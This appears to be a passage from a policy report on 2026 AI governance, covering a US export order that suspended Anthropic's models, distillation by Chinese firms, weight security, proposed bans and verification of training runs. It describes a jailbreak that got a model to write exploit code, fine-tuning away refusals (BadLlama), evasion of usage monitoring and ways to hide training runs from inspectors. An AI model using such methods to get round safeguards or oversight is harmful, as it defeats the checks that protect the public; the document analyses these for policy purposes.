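Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States, whereas the Diffusion Rule had exempted employees of American and allied companies. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement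 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

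The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown points out that the letter was also new because BIS had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that no other agency had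 reviewed the letter and that none needed to.

On June 26 a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

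With one letter to one company, the government ended access to both models within hours, which no chip rule has come close to achieving. The order worked because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. The same letter would not have ended access to Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could download. But the order also cut off American users whom the government had no reason to stop, and the capability that prompted it seems to have been widely available.

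### Open models abroad

Foreign developers took advantage of the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) recount in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets any business download the model and run it on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free from "the risk of export controls".

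Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. The order may have affected their timing and certainly helped their marketing, but large models take time to train, so the work must have started earlier. The longer trend that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe is stronger evidence of foreign competition. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many choose by price, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Most of the rise must also have come before June, so it is poor evidence of the order's effect.

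The order's effect on trust is harder to measure but may last longer. A foreign bank or ministry that builds its systems on an American model now knows that it can lose access without warning, a risk it wouldn't face with an open model on its own servers.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order said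 that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that summer looked much like licensing. On June 26 the company released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

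The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The centre is a think tank close to the Democratic Party and distrusts the president, but the intelligence firm Stratfor shares this reading and titled its own assessment *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The order's text supports the opposite view, since a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the law. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product is unlikely to refuse.

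The government finished its AI framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. State laws on large developers at least make their requirements public.

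A normal licence has published conditions, and the applicant can usually appeal a refusal. Developers under this framework may face much of the burden of a licence without those protections, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors equally. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The tests cover hacking, so a model whose only danger is that it could help design a biological virus might not qualify.

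### Weights that stay on the developer's servers

Conditional permission for AI models usually means that customers use a model over the internet while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can then check who its customers are, filter their requests and keep records of their activity. The Diffusion Rule deliberately left this kind of access unrestricted.

Anthropic's arrangements for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of conditional permission with close monitoring. The company let only vetted partners use the version with fewer safeguards. For the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each exchange and block anything that looks like an attack on software. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those requests. A blocked request goes to an older, weaker model. The company also keeps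 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attacks that get through.

Suppose such a filter screens 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are part of an attack. If it catches 99% of attack requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, it stops 99 attack requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A blocked request is therefore very weak evidence against a customer, and the developer needs the records to see whether the same account keeps trying.

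The main advantage of this design is that mistakes can be corrected. Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user the new filter at once, or close an attacker's account in the middle of an attack, neither of which is possible with a published model.

The monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company also had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it knew far less about its customers than an export licence normally requires. And the developer has a conflict of interest because it monitors the customers who pay it. Nvidia has the same conflict with its chip buyers. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

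### RAND's five security levels

Monitoring users does not constrain someone who steals the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed |
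|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

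Many of RAND's recommendations would reduce the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them. Every extra copy adds to the risk because a thief needs only one, but a developer with customers around the world wants copies in many data centres.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data leaves a protected system can slow their theft. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, along with a rule requiring two people to approve certain actions. It said these measures should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it did not promise protection against the most sophisticated state operations or insiders. Its stated goal is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3.

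It is hard to say exactly where laboratories stood in 2026, because a company's stated goal is weaker evidence than an independent test. Level 5 was probably still out of reach, since RAND had expected it to take years and to need help from national security agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump directed defence and intelligence agencies in June 2026 to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This directive suggests that officials didn't think companies could protect them alone.

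The models themselves also make RAND's scale less reliable. The scale measures attackers by people, months and dollars. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A criminal gang with a model like that could attempt an operation that RAND expected only from a state, so a laboratory can become less secure even if its defenses stay the same.

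### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this lawfully to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The leading American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

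In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said this was happening on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted.

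According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many routes, including cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. Their software switched routes when one closed, and they tested the answers in case the American company was deliberately degrading them.

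This is diversion of a service. Like splitting chip orders among shell companies, it is hard to detect because each part looks ordinary. Five billion tokens divided among 10,000 accounts is 500,000 each, which a busy programmer can use in a day. The usual penalty is losing the account, and a new one costs little, so the expected penalty is close to zero unless the developer can connect the accounts and identify the company behind them.

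How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is less certain. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, but DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even five billion tokens would be well under 0.1% of that. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal if it teaches a valuable skill, such as working through difficult problems. DeepSeek showed this in 2025, when it improved several smaller open models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from its own R1 model. Distillation probably saves a follower a lot of time and money, but the follower still needs its own chips, data and engineers.

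Distillation weakens the case for relying on security alone. Even if a laboratory reached RAND's security level 5, a competitor could still copy some of its model's abilities through the access it gives ordinary customers. If the competitor then publishes its own model's weights, as most of the six companies do, anyone can use those abilities.

### Proposals in Beijing and Washington

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models. The draft resembles the Diffusion Rule in several ways. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

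China's draft would put exports of new open-source models through simplified licensing, whereas the American Diffusion Rule required no licence for them. The Chinese commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, but a licensing requirement would let Beijing hold back a particular model later, even if licences are easy to get at first.

The Republican chairs of two House committees were more worried about Chinese weights entering the United States. Their November report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using these models.

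A ban on contractors using a model is much easier to enforce than a ban on downloading it. The government knows who its contractors are and can demand their records or cancel their contracts. The main difficulty would be recognising the model, because a company can retrain Qwen, rename it and build it into a larger product. The proposal might protect federal systems from hidden flaws, but it would not stop criminals from downloading and using the same model.

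### The dispute over open release

People who want to forbid the release of dangerous open models argue that rules applied after release come too late. A developer can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's open models for less than $200, without harming its general abilities. Licences that forbid misuse are no better protection, since a terrorist will ignore them and the developer can't see what the terrorist is doing. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers should not openly release some future models, at least at first, because the risks might be extreme.

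A ban of this kind would also be fairly easy to police within one country, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and anyone can see when they publish a model's weights. An anonymous leak would be harder to trace, but the developer would have to explain how it happened.

Opponents reply that if a national ban stops American companies from publishing models, users will download Chinese ones, and the United States will lose influence over how developers build and test them. Stratfor warned in June that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access speeds up foreign development. They correctly note that Chinese models moved closer to the frontier during three years of chip controls, but supporters of the controls say the gap would have closed faster without them, and the trend alone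 can't show which side is right.

The benefits of openness are easier to establish. BIS listed several when it exempted open weights in 2025. Independent researchers can study a model's risks and defences without asking its maker. Small companies have used open models for work where large developers have little expertise, such as specialised translation. Hospitals and governments can run them without sending private data to another company.

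An American ban would also face a legal obstacle, because the Constitution makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that export licensing of encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Judges might treat model weights differently from source code, because weights are long lists of numbers that no person wrote or can read.

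The two sides disagree most about how much danger one more open model adds. If criminals can already download something equally dangerous, banning the next release protects nobody. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak support this argument for that task. If a model is well ahead of anything public, delaying its release by even several months could help, because software companies could use the time to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its defensive partners for this purpose. Banning only models that fail tests for specific dangers would keep most of the benefits of openness, but the government would have to run those tests before publication and have the power to block their release.

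Such a ban would now change little for the leading American companies, which already keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. It would matter more for the strong American open models that the House chairs want as an alternative to Chinese ones. Its effect on the global supply of open models would depend mainly on China, which produces most of the best ones. If Beijing adopts its draft and refuses licences for its most capable models, the argument that a ban merely moves development abroad becomes much weaker.

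## Large training runs: prohibition or reporting and audit

A rule on training applies before there are any weights to steal or publish. A government can forbid runs above a certain size, or allow them if developers report them and accept checks. As of December 2026, prohibitions are still only proposals, while California and the European Union have reporting laws in force.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

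Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds of system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, set a lower threshold of matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

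The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. That much computing would cost about $14 million at the chip speed and rental price used earlier for the Diffusion Rule. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The pause is a ban that would turn into conditional permission. But if Congress refused to fund the department, the ban would continue with few people to enforce it.

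A separate clause covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six of them. The clause would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any of them, including inside a company. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

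Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the bill, but it bases its main objection on the sponsors' own press release, in which they stated that today's models can already automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the leading developers would be breaking the law as soon as it passed. The clause would also be hard to apply in court because prosecutors would have to prove that a system displays a trait, which could be as contentious as proving that an unlisted drug resembles a listed one.

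Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders like a fine, so even a modest chance of conviction might deter the large American companies.

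In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

American law would not stop a laboratory in China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement.

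### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence because it could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It borrows from the nuclear and chemical treaties, as did an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

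The 2025 draft sets its limits very low. The costs below assume the same chip speed and price as before.

| Training operations | Approximate cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Up to $14,000 | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | $14,000 to $1.4 million | Advance report, and approval by inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 | More than $1.4 million | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
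| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | More than $140,000 | Banned |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit anyone from repeating that run. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms.

A separate limit on chips makes the training limits enforceable. Nobody could keep a linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24.

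Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips, register them and move them into declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. For a run in the middle band, the developer would show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. That is a lot of supervision for a $14,000 experiment, which many university departments could afford.

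Breaches would lead first to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, members could act to disrupt the project. Enforcement looks weaker against the two leading members, the United States and China, which would initially make up the executive council. The council would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so on that wording either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking one takes three-quarters of the council. The draft partly compensates by protecting each government's own intelligence gathering.

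A ban on research into better training methods is the hardest part to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, and would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to enforce it. They dislike restricting research but argue that a limit on computing power alone would fail as algorithms improved.

Nuclear safeguards give a rough idea of the cost of inspection. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the average declared site held 10,000, there would be 2,200 sites, about three times the roughly 700 nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors. The IAEA spends a little over €150 million a year on safeguards, so the same spending per site would come to around €500 million a year. Permanent inspectors would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the price of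 the chips.

The treaty's larger drawback is that it would prevent some useful AI from being built. Existing models could keep running, and the treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and America's lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they make an exception here because a single violation anywhere could be fatal.

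### The reporting laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all let developers train a model of any size without asking permission.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
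| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |

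Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also send regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The law protects employees who report dangers, which matters because the state has no inspectors in the laboratories.

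Compliance with much of the law depends on whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the two sides disagreed about how to read the framework's wording. A company can reduce the risk of such accusations by promising less in its framework.

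California's fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is about $1 million, or 26 minutes of sales. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will then see records that regulators elsewhere know only from the developer's summary. The value of the audits will depend on the auditors' access and independence. Super Micro's employees allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and an AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor would face a similar temptation.

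The European rules give the regulator the strongest powers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce any "systemic" risks and protect the weights. The AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. When the Commission created the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but many of them work on other tasks, such as promoting European AI. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is largely unknown how willing it is to use these powers.

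So far, none of these laws amounts to permission with close monitoring. Regulators depend on developers to report training runs, and nobody routinely inspects data centres for unreported ones. The laws do create a public record, which lets journalists and employees compare a company's promises with its conduct.

Congress may also suspend the state rules. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, though states could still regulate how companies deploy them. The draft provides for outside verifiers but does not require companies to follow their recommendations. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan said the version she planned to introduce would require companies to do so.

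### How to verify a training run

To enforce either a ban or a reporting duty, a regulator must detect runs that developers conceal. The simplest evidence is the number of chips a developer has. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and a register of chip sales would show who has that many. The register would miss smuggled chips, however. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 chips have been smuggled into China, enough to do 10^26 operations in under five days if somebody could link them all.

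Electricity use is harder to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, which utilities would notice and satellites could detect as heat. But power readings can't reliably show whether the chips are training a model or running one. A run of 10^24 operations over 100 days would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial area.

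Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips have computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out without making developers hand over their models or data. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. To check a transcript, they would restart training from one saved copy of the weights and see whether it produces the next.

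The sample can be small if the forbidden run is large. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for such a run. Inspectors who examine 29 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. If the company used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 300 for the same chance. Partial re-running saves effort in the same way. If a developer has forged 5% of a transcript's 1,000 segments, re-running 59 of them gives a 95% chance of testing a forged one. For a run of 10^26 operations, re-running that many segments would still cost about $8 million.

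These odds assume that the chip's records have not been falsified. A government could try to hack the logging software or tamper with the hardware. Shavit wants the system to withstand such attacks but leaves several technical problems open. Even when training is reported truthfully, a re-run rarely matches it to the last digit, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheater can try to hide a forgery among them.

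Other gaps would remain even if the logs worked perfectly. Companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The method does not cover small runs on consumer hardware. It also can't stop anyone from copying a forbidden model's weights after the run.

Later proposals rely less on any single device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, many of the tools have yet to be built or tested against serious attack. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and relying more on built-in devices as these improve. The location checks now coming into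 use can help inspectors find a chip but don't reveal what it is computing.

Continuous access matters because the operator of a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the rules by completing 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Monthly inspections would be far too late to catch this, whereas nuclear inspectors monitoring spent fuel have months to detect a violation.

A developer might also spread a run over many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on up to 14 groups of eight H100s, linked over the internet across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which would put it in the treaty's monitored band. The treaty would count linked groups as one cluster, but an inspector who found one group would see only eight chips, half the permitted number. Larger models are harder to train this way because the sites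 must exchange much more data, so the method is a greater threat to the treaty's low limits than to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How a compute threshold loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of k each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26/k² in two years. The threshold in the law stays the same, so a developer can then train an equally capable model without crossing it.

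Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that k is about 3. That is probably too low now. A 2025 follow-up, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a higher rate. Reason also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

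METR did not measure k. But if training efficiency sped up by the same amount, each year would bring as much progress as two years did before, and k would rise from 3 to 3², or 9. The table shows both rates, with the price of a chip-hour held at $2.

| Time from now | Operations needed if k = 3 | Cost | Operations needed if k = 9 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $139 million | 10^26 | $139 million |
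| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | $190,000 |

At the slower rate, a model as capable as one only just covered by California's law today could be trained below the European threshold as well in a little over two years, or a little over one year at the faster rate. The price of using AI models has been falling faster still, but partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it would overstate how quickly the thresholds are eroding.

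The biggest developers will probably stay above the thresholds, because they use efficiency gains to do larger training runs. The models that fall below the thresholds will come from followers, who can match last year's best models with much less compute. An unchanged threshold is therefore a reasonable way to monitor the leading developers but a poor way to stop a dangerous capability from spreading.

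Regulators can lower a threshold, but they then have more developers to supervise. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also apply the stricter duties to a model below it. The draft treaty lets its director-general change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. It also tries to slow k by banning the research behind it. If that ban failed, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 within the treaty's unmonitored limit of 10^22 operations after about five years at the slower rate, or less than three at the faster one.

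### A bright line or a safety judgement

Supporters of prohibition argue that a limit on computing power is easier to verify than a judgement about safety. Before a run starts, an inspector can estimate its size from the number of chips and hours, but nobody can confidently predict the new model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but use computing power as the best measurable substitute. The draft treaty also makes violations easier to prove, since it presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Under SB 53, by contrast, a dispute can depend on how a company's own framework is interpreted.

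This is a good argument for numerical limits, but a reporting law can use them too. The 10^25 threshold would trigger a pause under the Sanders and Casar bill, and already triggers notification and testing in Europe. Not every prohibition sets a clear limit, either. To apply the bill's precursor clause, a court would have to decide whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, which is as uncertain as most safety judgements.

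Opponents reply that an unverifiable ban would restrain only developers willing to obey it. Large American companies would probably comply, because they are easy to find and their executives fear prison. A secret state project would continue, as the Soviet Biopreparat program did under the Biological Weapons Convention, and might gain on the companies that had stopped. Scher and colleagues largely accept this point, so they insist on global membership and intrusive inspection.

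A ban could still slow a secret project, because followers learn from the leaders' published research and train on answers from the leaders' models, and both sources would shrink if the leaders stopped. The length of the delay depends on how close behind the project was when the ban began. Reporting laws would also miss a secret project, since it wouldn't file reports, but they burden the companies that obey them much less than a ban does.
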